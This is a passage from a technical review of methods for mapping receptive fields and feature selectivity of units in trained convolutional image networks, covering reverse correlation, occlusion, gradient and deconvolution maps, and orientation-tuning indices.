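a_w = C⁻¹a, where C = (1/N) Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ.

The method assumes that the images have a mean of zero. The result is proportional to the weights from a linear regression of the responses on the pixels.

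If normally distributed images contain 17 times as much of the smooth pattern g as of the checkerboard k, the variance of g is 17² = 289 times that of k. For a unit that applies a ReLU to g·x + 3k·x, the raw average is then proportional to 289g + 3k, and the checkerboard is almost invisible. Whitening divides each part by its variance and gives g + 3k, the true weights. It also divides the sampling error in k by a much smaller number than the error in g, which is why whitened averages often look noisy.

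Whitening works here because, for normally distributed images, the mean of x times the response equals C times the mean gradient of the response. If the response depends only on g·x, every gradient is a multiple of g, so the average is a multiple of Cg, and multiplying it by C⁻¹ recovers g up to scale. Photographs are not normally distributed. Their edges create dependencies among many pixels at once, which covariance does not capture because it only describes pairs. Sharpee, Rust and Bialek show in *Analyzing neural responses to natural signals* that even a slight departure from a normal distribution adds a term to the average that whitening does not remove. This term is zero if the response is linear.

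They measured the error on a simulated simple cell with one known filter and a noisy threshold. The images were 30 × 30 patches of photographs. To rule out sampling error, they weighted each patch by the cell's exact firing rate instead of counting spikes. The whitened average still had an overlap of only about 0.14 with the true filter, on a scale where 1 means the same pattern and 0 means nothing in common. Whitening recovered the filter when they replaced the photographs with normally distributed images that had the same covariance. It also worked on photographs when they added enough noise to the cell to make its response nearly linear. The failure therefore requires both non-normal images and a nonlinear response, and a trained network tested on photographs has both.

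### Maximally informative dimensions

Sharpee and colleagues propose a method that doesn't depend on the distribution of the images. Choose a candidate pattern v, calculate v·x for every image, and sort the values into bins. Let p_b be the share of all images in bin b, and let q_b be the share after weighting each image by its response. The information that v carries about the response is

I(v) = Σ q_b log₂(q_b / p_b),

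summed over the bins. If v tells us nothing about the response, the two histograms are the same and I(v) is zero. For our unit r = max(0, g·x) under white noise, I(v) is about 1.41 bits for v = g and zero for any pattern orthogonal to g. The algorithm searches for the pattern with the highest I(v), which is the *maximally informative dimension*. It climbs the gradient of I(v) but sometimes accepts a step down, to avoid getting stuck at a local maximum.

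This raised the overlap with the simulated simple cell's true filter from 0.14 to 0.92, using about 50,000 spikes. The expected error is proportional to the number of pixels divided by the number of spikes.

The method can also search for several patterns together. The researcher first calculates the total information in the responses, then adds patterns until they account for all of it. For a simulated cell with two filters, the best single pattern captured about 60% of the information, but Sharpee and colleagues point out that even a random pattern has a high probability of reaching 60% on photographs, because patterns in natural scenes are so strongly correlated. Two patterns captured about 90%, matching the true filters within the noise. The search has to include enough patterns from the start, because with correlated images, searching for one pattern in a two-filter cell can return a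 pattern that is not a combination of the two true filters.

The method assumes that the response depends on only a few patterns, and Sharpee and colleagues expect it to be most useful when there are ten or fewer. A complex cell may fit that description, but it is much less clear that a unit several layers up in a convolutional network does, since thousands of kernels and ReLUs may lie between it and the image.

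### White noise in trained networks

Borji and Lin (2019), in *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*, applied the response-weighted average to two trained convolutional networks. One had two convolutional layers and classified handwritten digits from MNIST, and the other had six and classified small colour photographs from CIFAR-10 into ten categories. They fed each network one million random images and averaged the images, weighting each by a single unit's response. For MNIST they show averages for units in both convolutional layers, with theoretical receptive fields 5 and 14 pixels wide. For CIFAR-10 they show averages for units in four layers, with fields 3, 5, 14 and 32 pixels wide, the last of which covers the whole image.

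The averages contained oriented edges and other structure similar to what other visualisation methods show. Borji and Lin also compared the averages with the trained kernels and reported that the two were exactly the same. They show this comparison only for the first layer, where theory predicts a match because each unit has a single kernel. The result confirms that a million images are enough to recover small kernels. The deeper layers had no known answer to compare with, so the structure in their averages at most suggests what those units detect. Borji and Lin left covariance analysis for future work, so their study cannot show whether the deeper averages blend several patterns.

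They also had to replace the ReLUs in the CIFAR-10 network's convolutional layers with tanh, a smooth function whose output runs from −1 to 1, because some filters were dead with ReLUs. Tanh gives a non-zero response to almost every image, so almost every image contributes to the average. But it also gives negative responses to negative inputs, where a ReLU would give zero, and it flattens strong positive responses. The altered units therefore compute something different from ReLU units with the same weights, so their averages are weaker evidence about ordinary networks.

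*Fundamental principles of cortical computation* (2016) had earlier applied covariance analysis to an artificial network, using 500,000 random colour frames of 10 × 10 pixels. The network learned without labels and had a layer modelled on complex cells. All four units shown had several excitatory patterns and also suppressive ones. Each frame had only 300 values, so the covariance table was small and there were more than 1,600 frames per dimension.

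*Reconstructed spatial receptive field structures by reverse correlation technique* (2021) later applied reverse correlation to a larger network, the 16-layer image classifier VGG16, and used striped gratings to measure each unit's tuning for orientation and spatial frequency.

### Why deep units need so many images

White noise almost never contains an eye, a wheel or even a long smooth curve. A deep unit that needs such a pattern rarely responds, so few images contribute to the average. If the unit never responds, the average is zero divided by zero. Sharpee and colleagues mention the same difficulty in higher areas of the visual cortex, where white noise is less effective than natural images. Fu warns that mapping these areas with simpler stimuli such as spots and bars may lead researchers to misread the receptive fields.

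We can estimate how many images this method needs by considering a unit that responds only above a threshold, r = max(0, g·x − 4). About one white-noise image in 30,000 activates it. If its receptive field is 8 × 8 pixels, a million images produce about 32 responses, and the resulting average has a correlation of roughly 0.92 with g. Without the threshold, about 650 images would give the same correlation. If the same unit had a greyscale receptive field 195 pixels wide, the width Araujo and colleagues calculated for AlexNet's final feature maps, a million images would give a correlation of only 0.09. Reaching 0.92 would take about 600 million images.

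Borji and Lin's tests on ImageNet classifiers show that random images can fail to elicit most of a deep network's classes. They gave several trained networks a million images each and counted the classes each network never chose. ResNet152 never chose 564 of the 1,000 classes, and GoogLeNet put every image in the same class. The images were 32 × 32 pixels, while the networks had been trained on images 224 pixels wide, which probably made the result worse. But the images were random mixtures of patterns taken from CIFAR-10 photographs, which should have made them more effective than pure white noise.

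Adding structure to the noise can reduce the number of images needed. Borji and Lin averaged the noise images that the MNIST network assigned to each digit. The averages began to look like digits after about 10,000 images of white noise, but about 100 were enough when the images came from a briefly trained generator and contained faint traces of digits. However, an average of such images will tend to look like a digit whatever the network does, and whitening may not remove the traces, because the images are not normally distributed.

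A deep unit can also respond almost equally to every noise image. Most of its response is then a constant, which adds no signal to the average but amplifies the noise that hasn't averaged out. Subtracting the mean response from every rᵢ before weighting removes this source of error. The weights then sum to zero, so the researcher has to divide by the number of images instead of by that sum.

By the identity behind whitening, the mean of r times x over white noise equals the mean gradient of the response. In an artificial network, backpropagation computes that gradient directly for each image, which is more efficient than estimating it by averaging noise images. For r = max(0, g·x), one image that activates the unit gives g exactly. A deeper unit's gradient varies from image to image, so its response-weighted average of noise images blends many local patterns. This blend describes how the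 unit behaves in noise, but photographs may activate a different set of ReLUs.

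## Receptive fields from natural images

Photographs contain the eyes, wheels and long curves that white noise almost never produces, so a large collection will usually include some that drive a deep unit strongly. To find them, a researcher runs the network on the whole collection, notes where the channel responds most strongly in each photograph, and cuts out the theoretical receptive field at that position. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020) reports that people predict a unit's responses better from the natural images that activate it most than from optimised ones. But a patch usually contains several things, and Nguyen and colleagues point out that a unit that responds to a bird on a branch could be responding to the bird or to the branch.

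### Mean patches

One way to separate the relevant pattern from its surroundings is to average many patches. Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity*, call the result the *neuron feature*:

NF = (1/N) Σ wⱼIⱼ, with wⱼ = aⱼ/a_max.

Here Iⱼ is the j-th patch, aⱼ is the unit's response to it, and a_max is the unit's highest response to any image. The neuron feature is a response-weighted average of at most 100 patches, including only those with a response above 70% of the maximum. The weights therefore lie between 0.7 and 1, so the neuron feature is almost a plain mean of the top patches.

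Averaging 100 patches reduces the contrast of unrelated detail to about a tenth. A pattern that appears at the same place in every patch keeps its full contrast, and one that appears in half the patches keeps half. A sharp average therefore means the top patches share a pattern at nearly the same position, size and angle. Rafegas and colleagues found many sharp averages in VGG-M, a network with five convolutional layers trained on ImageNet. The averages showed oriented edges in the first layer, textures, blobs, bars and curves in the second, and dog and human faces, cars and flowers at several sizes in the later layers.

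Other units had blurred averages, meaning that their top patches differ from one another. A unit's top patches can differ because it tolerates changes in position or pose, responds to opposite contrasts (as one AlexNet channel does), or responds to dissimilar patterns. Rafegas and colleagues speculate that units with blurred averages belong to a distributed code, in which many units together represent an object. The blur is weak evidence for this, because a unit that responded only to dogs, but in any pose, would also have a blurred average. Distinguishing these cases requires examining the individual patches.

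Even a sharp average may show things that don't affect the unit's response. Suppose g lies entirely in the left half of the receptive field and h in the right half, and the unit computes max(0, g·x). Suppose the amounts of g and h in the images are normally distributed, with equal variances and a correlation of 0.8. The mean of the top patches is then proportional to g + 0.8h, although h has no effect on the response. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) gives a realistic example, in which a unit's top images show aeroplanes in the sky and we can't tell from them whether the unit responds only when the sky is present.

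Mean patches also overstate coarse structure, as unwhitened response-weighted averages do, even when they include only the patches that produce the strongest responses. A smooth mean patch is therefore poor evidence that the unit does not respond to fine detail.

Rafegas and colleagues also derive two numbers from the top patches. One is the colour index, which depends on the angle between the black-to-white axis and the direction in colour space along which the neuron feature's pixels vary most. The index is 0 when the angle is 0 degrees and 1 when it is 90 degrees. Pixels on which the patches agree count for more. By this measure, about 40% of the units in the first layer were colour-selective, 30% in the second and around 20% in deeper layers.

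The class index is (N − M)/(N − 1), where M is the number of different ImageNet classes among the N top patches. It is 1 if the patches all come from one class and 0 if they all come from different classes. More than half of the fifth-layer units scored above 0.6, which means their 100 top patches came from fewer than about 40 of the 1,000 classes. The index doesn't depend on the average being sharp, because it uses the labels of the individual images.

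### Occlusion maps

Covering part of a photograph is a more direct test of whether the unit uses that part. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, built their occlusion maps as follows:

1. Run the network on 200,000 photographs, about half of scenes and half of objects, and select those that produce the unit's highest responses.
2. Make about 5,000 copies of each selected photograph, each with an 11 × 11 square of random pixels at a different place. Neighbouring squares are 3 pixels apart, so on an image 224 pixels wide there are 72 positions along each side.
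3. Run the network on every copy and record how much the response differs from the response to the original. This gives a map for each photograph, with high values where covering the image matters.
4. Shift each map so that the position with the highest response is at the centre. The maps are comparable because all positions of a channel share the same weights.
5. Average the shifted maps.

In the example with g on the left and h on the right, covering the right half changes nothing, so the occlusion map correctly leaves that half empty.

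Zhou and colleagues applied the method to two networks with AlexNet's architecture, one that they had trained to recognise scenes from the Places collection and one trained to recognise objects from ImageNet. The table gives the width of the receptive fields in pixels.

| Layer | Theoretical | Empirical, Places network | Empirical, ImageNet network |
|---|---|---|---|
| pool1 | 19 | 17.8 ± 1.6 | 17.9 ± 1.6 |
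| pool2 | 67 | 37.4 ± 5.9 | 36.7 ± 5.4 |
| conv3 | 99 | 52.1 ± 10.6 | 51.1 ± 9.9 |
| conv4 | 131 | 60.0 ± 13.7 | 60.4 ± 16.0 |
| pool5 | 195 | 72.0 ± 20.0 | 70.3 ± 21.6 |

At pool5, the empirical field is 37% as wide as the theoretical one and covers about 14% of its area. The average field sizes in the two networks differ by less than 2 pixels at every layer, although the networks learned different tasks from different photographs. The architecture therefore seems to influence the average size more than the training images do.

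The size of the covering square limits the precision of the map. A single important pixel affects the response wherever the square overlaps it, so it produces a spot 11 pixels wide. This hardly matters at pool5, but at pool1 the method cannot distinguish a field 19 pixels wide from one several pixels narrower.

Occlusion can also miss a pattern that has a substitute elsewhere in the image. For example, the unit that computes max(g·x, h·x), with g and h in separate places, has a response of 5 to an image where g·x = h·x = 5. If a square covers only one pattern, the other keeps the response at 5, so the map is blank unless one square covers both.

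The result also depends on what is used to cover part of the image. Fu notes that if a unit responds to fine texture, replacing that texture with random pixels may hardly change the response, because random pixels also contain fine texture. A plain grey square avoids this problem but adds four edges to the image.

### Gradients and the effective receptive field

Computing a gradient takes one forward and one backward pass per photograph, while an occlusion map takes thousands of runs. Luo and colleagues set the gradient to 1 at the chosen unit and 0 at all the others in its layer, then backpropagate to the pixels. They call the region with non-negligible gradients the *effective receptive field*, which is an empirical receptive field measured by sensitivity to small changes.

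The gradient varies from image to image, so a general map requires averaging over many images. Positive and negative values would partly cancel in the average, so *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field* (2021) adds up only the positive values, and *Context-Guided Semantic Alignment for Feature Fusion Networks* (2026) uses absolute values. The 2026 paper measured effective receptive fields in ResNet-50 over 5,000 photographs and found that their size closely followed the network's downsampling by a factor of 2.

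Luo and colleagues also explain why the effective field is so much smaller than the theoretical one. Consider n convolutional layers with stride 1, kernels of width k, all weights equal to 1 and no ReLUs. A pixel's gradient is then the number of routes from that pixel to the unit. Along one dimension, four layers with k = 2 give the counts 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1. As the number of layers grows, the counts approach a bell curve (a normal distribution) with a standard deviation of

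√(n(k² − 1)/12).

The theoretical width is n(k − 1) + 1, which grows in proportion to n, while the bell curve widens only in proportion to √n. With k = 3, ten layers give a theoretical width of 21 pixels and a standard deviation of 2.6 pixels, and forty layers give a width of 81 and a standard deviation of 5.2. If the effective field is everything within two standard deviations of the centre, it is about half as wide as the theoretical field with ten layers and about a quarter as wide with forty.

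The same argument works for random weights, because the variance of the gradient spreads from layer to layer in the same way. In networks with 3 × 3 kernels, Luo and colleagues found that the width grew roughly as n^0.56, close to the predicted n^0.5. Strides above 1 enlarged the field considerably, and their analysis shows that skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged, make the field smaller.

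Training also changes the effective field, which does not follow from the argument about random weights. In the network with the 505-pixel theoretical field, training widened the effective field from about 100 pixels to about 150. Another network, trained on 32-pixel CIFAR-10 images, had a theoretical field of 74 pixels, but even after training its effective field did not fill the image.

Gradients and occlusion can give different maps for the same unit, because the gradient shows where a small change would affect the response, while occlusion shows which parts of the particular photographs produced it. If a unit computes max(0, g·x), its gradient is g in every photograph that activates it. Covering an area with mid-grey removes only what that area contributed to g·x, which is nothing if the area was already mid-grey.

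### Projection back to pixels

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, wanted to show the pattern inside each photograph as well as its location. Their deconvolutional network runs the original network's operations in reverse. For one photograph, they keep the chosen unit's response and set all the others in its layer to zero. They then send the signal down through each layer in three steps:

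- *Unpool:* put each value back at the position where max pooling found the largest response. The forward pass has stored these positions, called switches.
- *Rectify:* set negative values to zero.
- *Filter:* apply the layer's kernels, flipped vertically and horizontally.

"Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks" shows the projections for each channel's nine strongest responses beside the original patches. The patches for one fifth-layer channel appear to have little in common, but their projections show the grass in the background, not the objects in front of it.

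*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* shows that the deconvolutional network's procedure differs from computing a gradient only at the ReLU step. Backpropagation stops the signal wherever the ReLU's input was negative in the forward pass, whereas the deconvolutional network stops it wherever the returning signal is negative. *Guided backpropagation*, which Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) introduced in *Striving for Simplicity*, applies both rules and produces cleaner pictures.

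Springenberg and colleagues also found that a projection depends heavily on the photograph. They trained a network without max pooling, so it had no switches and they could project a unit without choosing a photograph. The projections showed clear patterns for units in the first three layers but no recognisable structure for units in higher layers. They argued that higher units are more invariant, so no single pattern represents them and a reconstruction needs a photograph to guide it.

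Much of the detail in a projection may therefore come from the photograph. In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) prove that in a three-layer network with random weights and enough filters, guided backpropagation approximately returns the input image, regardless of the output unit. Max pooling makes the deconvolutional network behave similarly. In a trained VGG16 network, both methods gave almost the same picture of a cat for different output units, while the plain gradient changed greatly.

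This makes projections weak evidence about the pattern a unit detects, though they may still reliably show where the pattern is. Zeiler and Fergus moved a grey square across three photographs and found that a channel's total activity dropped sharply when the square covered the area shown in the projection.

### Fu's comparison of bars and photographs

Neuroscientists often locate a cell's receptive field with simple bars of light, but they have no independent map to check the result against. Fu tested this practice in AlexNet, VGG16 and ResNet18, where researchers can build such a map from photographs and gradients.

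The stimuli were 33,984 black or white bars in four lengths, three ratios of width to length and eight orientations, at positions across the whole theoretical receptive field. To make a *bar map*, Fu kept the bars that produced more than half of the strongest bar response, drew each one in white on an empty background, weighted it by its response and added them up. The map outlines the region that drives the unit but does not show whether the unit prefers light or dark. Fu measured responses before the ReLU, so they could be negative, and made a separate map from the bars that produced the most negative responses.

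To make the reference maps, Fu searched 50,000 ImageNet photographs for the 100 patches that drove each unit most strongly, taking at most one from each photograph. Fu used guided backpropagation to compute a map for each patch, then averaged the 100 maps. Fu made a second reference map from the 100 patches that suppressed the unit most.

The main measure of agreement was the area that both maps marked, divided by the area that at least one marked. In AlexNet, this overlap was highest in the second convolutional layer and fell in the later ones. It also fell with depth in VGG16. ResNet18 had no clear trend, and its overlap peaked at the sixth layer. Fu suspects skip connections are responsible, but did not test this. Several of ResNet18's last layers also have theoretical receptive fields larger than the image, which makes their maps hard to interpret.

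The centres of the maps gave a similar result. In AlexNet's second layer, the horizontal positions of the centres in the excitatory bar maps and reference maps had a correlation of 0.81, and the correlation fell quickly in deeper layers. Part of this fall occurs because nearly all the deeper reference maps are centred in the theoretical field, so their positions vary little and even small errors in the bar maps would lower the correlation. But the bar maps' centres also scattered widely, so their positions did differ substantially from those of the reference maps.

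A third measure, the pixel-by-pixel correlation between the maps, showed no trend with depth. Fu gives it less weight because large areas of both maps are close to zero, which raises the correlation even when the marked regions differ. The cutoff was set at half the strongest response after a trial on AlexNet, where cutoffs between 0.4 and 0.7 gave the best agreement with the reference maps. The bars therefore did poorly in deep layers even though the cutoff had been chosen for good agreement.

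Fu considered three explanations for the poor agreement. The reference maps might be wrong, the bars might drive the units too weakly, or the units might need colour.

To test the reference maps, Fu made occlusion maps from the same patches, using squares of random pixels a tenth as wide as the theoretical field. Occlusion records any change in the response, so Fu compared these maps with the sum of the excitatory and suppressive reference maps and found them almost identical. This is good evidence that guided backpropagation finds the right location, despite the problems that Nie and colleagues describe, but Fu measured the match with the same pixel-by-pixel correlation that overstates agreement between mostly empty maps. Both methods also used the same photographs, so other photographs might have produced a different map.

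It was easier to show that the bars were weak stimuli. For most AlexNet units, the best bar produced less than half the average response to the ten best photograph patches, and no unit responded more strongly to its best bar than to its best patch. Some units had blank bar maps because no bar gave a positive response. A unit in AlexNet's third layer has 13 × 13 positions, so 50,000 photographs provide over 8 million patches, about 250 times the number of bars. This advantage in numbers is unlikely to explain the whole difference in response, because many of the patches overlap and the bars covered the whole receptive field systematically.

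Colour explained only some of the failures. Fu repeated the experiment with 135,936 bars in eight colours, including black and white. One third-layer unit responds to magenta spots near the centre of its field. Black and white bars had placed its field on the right, but the coloured bars placed it correctly. On average, agreement still fell with depth in AlexNet and VGG16. Fu also measured how much each unit's response changed when a photograph's red, green and blue channels were swapped, and this sensitivity did not predict how well black and white bars mapped the unit.

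Fu concludes that bars are unreliable for mapping receptive fields beyond the early and middle layers, and suggests that the same may be true of higher areas of the brain. A deep unit may respond weakly to a bar in one place and strongly to an object in another, so a bar map that differs from a photograph map may still be accurate for bars. But the bar map would mislead an experimenter who used it to decide where to show objects.

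The thesis also describes how to map receptive fields with activation maximisation. Fu starts from each of a unit's ten best patches and alters it by gradient ascent to increase the central unit's response. Subtracting the original patch leaves only the changes. Fu then averages the three colour channels, takes absolute values and averages the ten results. The final map shows where gradient ascent altered the image, but not the pattern it created there.

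For the unit max(0, g·x), every step adds a multiple of g, so the map is the absolute value of g and marks exactly the pixels that affect the unit. After one step, the change is the gradient at the starting patch, the quantity that Luo and colleagues measure. Further steps can reveal areas that become important only once the search has strengthened a pattern. The map still depends on the starting patches, as with any gradient ascent.

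Averaging the colour channels before taking absolute values can also hide changes to the image. If a unit prefers red to green, the search raises the red values and lowers the green ones, and the two changes can cancel in the average. The thesis reports no results for the gradient-ascent maps, so it is unclear how well they match the occlusion maps.

### What the image collection determines

Occlusion and gradient maps show where in its receptive field a unit is sensitive, and top patches show which of the available photographs activate it most. Neither method can reveal a pattern that is missing from the photographs. Most units probably respond to such patterns, since Xiao and Kreiman's optimised images usually activated units more strongly than any ImageNet photograph did.

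Changing the image collection can completely change the description of a unit. *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) compared the labels that NetDissect gave the same units when it used two different collections of annotated photographs, ADE20k and Pascal. NetDissect labels a unit with the concept whose outlined regions best match the places where the unit responds strongly. Of the 123 units that responded strongly to concepts in both collections, 69 received very different labels. Only 7 of the 69 responded strongly to both of the concepts they were labelled with, so polysemantic units, which respond to more than one concept, account for few of the disagreements.

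The number of patches also matters. Nguyen and colleagues warn that the nine best images may show only one of several kinds of pattern that a unit prefers. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022) generates verbal descriptions of units. These fitted the top 0.1% of images well, but images sampled from the top 1% and 5% often showed quite different things, though less often for units that detect simple properties such as colour. The paper suggests that the collection had too few images of each complex concept to fill the top 5%. A shortage of images cannot fully explain the behaviour of a unit in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024), which responded most strongly to snow and more weakly, but consistently, to dogs, so that its top images would never have shown the dogs.

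*Don't trust your eyes* (2023) argues that one could easily build a network in which a unit's top photographs don't show what the unit usually responds to. Nothing in ordinary training favours such a network, but someone could build one to hide what a unit does.

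## Orientation selectivity

Many units in a convolutional network respond to edges or stripes at a particular angle. Orientation is convenient for comparing activation maximisation with averages of photographs, because a preferred angle is easy to see in a picture and neuroscientists have standard ways to measure it.

### Mean patches and optimised images for the same channels

In *Interpretation of ResNet by Visualization of Preferred Stimulus in Receptive Fields*, Kobayashi and Shouno (2020) made both kinds of picture for the same channels of ResNet34, a 34-layer network with skip connections. They also trained PlainNet34, which has the same layers but no skip connections. Both networks learned to classify ImageNet photographs.

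A unit's mean patch is the average of the pixels in its theoretical receptive field, taken over every ImageNet validation image (a photograph kept out of training) that gave a positive response. Each patch counts equally, however weak the response. For a unit with response r = max(0, g·x) to white noise x, the plain mean is 0.80g and the response-weighted average is 1.25g, so equal weights lower the contrast without changing the pattern.

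Kobayashi and Shouno optimised each image to maximise either the response of the unit at the centre of the grid or the channel's mean response over all positions. Each image started blank and went through 31 steps of Adam, a version of gradient ascent that adapts the step size for each pixel, with a very weak length penalty.

They compared the pictures at three depths. The theoretical receptive field is 11 pixels wide in the first max-pooling layer, 27 in the third convolutional layer and 59 in the seventh.

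Both methods found oriented units and double-opponent colour units, which respond to contrasts between opposing colours in neighbouring areas, such as red beside green. The optimised images for single units resembled the mean patches. In the higher layers, the optimised images showed more detail than the mean patches, which showed only broad trends. The images for whole channels looked best, but they varied with the search settings.

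That extra detail is hard to interpret. The smooth averages are weak evidence that it doesn't reflect the unit's preferences, but if some of the detail in an optimised image changes with the settings, those preferences cannot explain all of it. Kobayashi and Shouno judged the similarity by eye from a few example channels and did not count the oriented units.

Researchers found that channels with the same number had similar preferences in different layers of ResNet34, and attributed this to the skip connections. A block of layers with input x and computation F outputs x + F(x), so channel 18 of the output contains channel 18 of the input. A stripe pattern in the seventh layer may therefore be largely a copy of the first layer's pattern and reveal little about the convolutions in between.

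### Virtual filters

Kobayashi and Shouno also used a method that needs no images at all. It combines the weights of two layers into a single picture, the *virtual filter*. Let w_k be the kernel of first-layer channel k, and let v_k be the small grid of weights that a second-layer unit applies to that channel. The virtual filter is

W = Σ v_k* w_k,

summed over the channels, where v_k* is the weight in v_k with the largest absolute value. Teramoto and Shouno had devised the formula for the second layer of a VGG network. In ResNet34, Kobayashi and Shouno applied it to a convolution on a skip connection. They found that the strongest weights went to similar first-layer filters, and compared this to the columns of the visual cortex, where neighbouring cells have similar preferences.

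The formula ignores the ReLU between the layers. Suppose a second-layer unit has a weight of 1 on both a filter g and its negative, −g. The unit computes max(0, g·x) + max(0, −g·x), which equals |g·x|, so it responds strongly to both g and −g, but its virtual filter is g − g = 0, a blank image.

Keeping one weight per channel also discards the spatial arrangement. A unit might detect a long vertical edge by adding the responses of one short-edge filter at three vertically stacked positions. The virtual filter keeps only one of the three, so it shows a short edge. Detectors of long edges usually have narrower orientation tuning than detectors of short ones, so the virtual filter would make the unit look more tolerant of rotation than it is.

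Reading orientation from individual kernels has similar problems. *Why Convolutional Networks Learn Oriented Bandpass Filters* (2020) fitted a mathematical model of an oriented filter to every kernel in AlexNet, ResNet50 and VGG16. In AlexNet, the median error was below 0.04 in the first layer and below 0.02 in the later ones. But later kernels are small, which makes them easier to fit, and they operate on other channels instead of pixels. A good fit in a later layer therefore doesn't show that the unit prefers one orientation in the image.

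### Channels that no photograph activates

Thirteen channels in ResNet34's first max-pooling layer output zero for every validation image, compared with two in PlainNet34, so these channels have no mean patch. Kobayashi and Shouno don't show optimised images for them either. If the ReLU's output for a blank image is zero, a search starting from that image would have to maximise the weighted sum before the ReLU.

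Kobayashi and Shouno tested whether silent channels affect the network by adding noise to them at every position and measuring the change in the loss, the number that training tries to reduce. They drew the noise from a standard normal distribution and set negative values to zero.

| Network | Silent channels | Loss change, noise in all of them | Loss change, noise in one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
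| ResNet34 | 13 | +1.27 | +0.024 |
| PlainNet34 | 2 | −0.0000017 | −0.0000008 |

If the loss is the usual cross-entropy, a rise of 1.27 means that the probability ResNet34 gave to the correct class typically fell by a factor of about 3.6. Later layers of ResNet34 therefore use these channels, but this doesn't mean that the first-layer units detect anything. Kobayashi and Shouno suggest that later layers may use some channels for features unrelated to the first layer's filters, since the skip connections carry the same channels through many layers. Noise added early would then corrupt those features. Kobayashi and Shouno did not test this hypothesis.

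### Sharpness

Even if both methods find the correct orientation, neither picture shows how far an edge can turn before the unit stops responding. Consider a unit that computes

r = max(0, g·x)^p.

A single ReLU gives p = 1. With a larger p, a unit's response rises faster than the contrast of its preferred pattern. Several layers of thresholds can have a similar effect.

Wherever g·x is positive, the gradient p(g·x)^(p−1) g points along g for every p, so activation maximisation returns ρg. The response-weighted average under white noise also points along g, because the response depends only on g·x. If an edge turns far enough to halve g·x, the response falls to 0.5 of its maximum when p = 1, but to 0.5³ = 0.125 when p = 3.

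The length of the average depends on p. It is 1.25 for p = 1 and 1.88 for p = 3. Rescaling the average for display removes this information, and even the original length does not identify p reliably. A unit with a plain threshold, r = max(0, g·x − 1), gives an average of length 1.90, which is nearly the same as for p = 3.

### Tuning curves from gratings

A tuning curve directly measures how sharply selective a unit is for orientation. The usual stimulus is a grating, an image of parallel light and dark stripes whose brightness follows a sine wave, shown at evenly spaced angles.

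The response also depends on the stripes' width and their phase (sideways position). A unit that responds most to a bright stripe at the centre of its field may output zero when a dark stripe is there, so *End-to-end topographic networks as models of cortical map formation* used several phases at each of eight angles and kept the highest response. *Why Are Deep Representations Good Perceptual Quality Features?* (2018) measured sensitivity to stripe width separately, using circular patterns that have no dominant orientation.

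We can apply this to the power-law unit. Let θ be the angle between the grating and the unit's preferred orientation, and suppose that g·x at the best phase falls off as exp(2(cos 2θ − 1)), relative to its maximum. This is a bell-shaped curve that repeats every 180 degrees, as orientation does. Raising it to the power p gives exp(κ(cos 2θ − 1)) with κ = 2p. Mohan, Naganoor and colleagues (2026), in *IRIS*, a study of vision transformers, give the half-width of such a curve, which is the turn that halves the response:

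half-width = ½ arccos(1 − (ln 2)/κ).

The result is 24.6 degrees for p = 1 and 13.9 degrees for p = 3.

Repeating the measurement at another contrast can distinguish a power law from a threshold. For a power law, doubling the contrast multiplies the response by the same factor at every angle, so the half-width doesn't change. For a threshold fixed at half the largest value of g·x at the original contrast, doubling the contrast increases the half-width from 15.6 to 20.0 degrees.

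Tuning curves can also replace judgement by eye in classifying units by their response to colour. *How Convolutional Neural Network Architecture Biases Learned Opponency and Colour Tuning* (2020) classifies a unit as hue-opponent if its hue tuning curve crosses a baseline, with some hues raising the response above it and others lowering the response below it. The paper shows these curves beside gradient pictures for four units, three of them double-opponent.

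### An index of selectivity

To compare thousands of units, researchers usually reduce each tuning curve to one number. A standard choice is

L = |Σ R(θ_k) e^(2iθ_k)| / Σ R(θ_k),

where R(θ_k) is the response at angle θ_k. The formula treats each response as an arrow whose length is R(θ_k) and whose direction is twice the stimulus angle. It adds the arrows and divides the length of the result by the total response. Doubling the angles gives gratings at 0 and 180 degrees, which are the same stimulus, the same direction, and gives perpendicular gratings opposite directions.

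If the responses at 0, 45, 90 and 135 degrees are 10, 4, 0 and 4, the arrows for 45 and 135 degrees cancel, so L = 10/18 = 0.56. L is 0 if the unit responds equally at every angle, and 1 if it responds at only one.

An older index, (R_pref − R_orth)/R_pref, compares only the responses at the preferred and perpendicular orientations. It equals 1 in the four-angle example, although the unit also responds at 45 and 135 degrees. For the power-law unit, it rises only from 0.98 to 1.00 as p goes from 1 to 3, while L rises from 0.70 to 0.91.

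The older index also exaggerates weak selectivity, because it treats whichever angle happens to give the largest response as the preferred one. Mazurek, Kager and Van Hooser (2014), in *Robust quantification of orientation selectivity and direction selectivity*, simulated a noisy cell with no orientation preference and obtained an index of 0.58. An artificial unit has no such noise, but its average response still varies by chance when a researcher uses different photographs at each angle. Mazurek and colleagues also warn that many papers divide by R_pref + R_orth instead, so responses of 10 and 5 give 0.33 rather than 0.5.

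L can also miss orientation selectivity. A unit that responds equally to horizontal and vertical stripes, but not to orientations in between, has L = 0, the same as a unit with no preference.

### Orientation tuning in trained networks

Lima, Beyeler and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction*, showed gratings to eight convolutional encoders of different designs, including versions of AlexNet and ResNet-18. They had trained the encoders, each followed by a recurrent layer, to predict the activity of cells in mouse visual cortex. They treated each encoder's 108 final outputs as its units, rather than channels read at one position. Most of the models had moderate orientation selectivity, with an index of 0.297 ± 0.085. They report the "global" version of the index, which is usually L. If so, responses of 10, 6.3, 2.5 and 6.3 at the four angles would give roughly this value.

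Although this figure is modest, the outputs together contained a lot of information about orientation. A linear classifier using all of them chose the correct one of eight orientations 78% of the time for the best encoder design and 41% of the time for ShuffleNet, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

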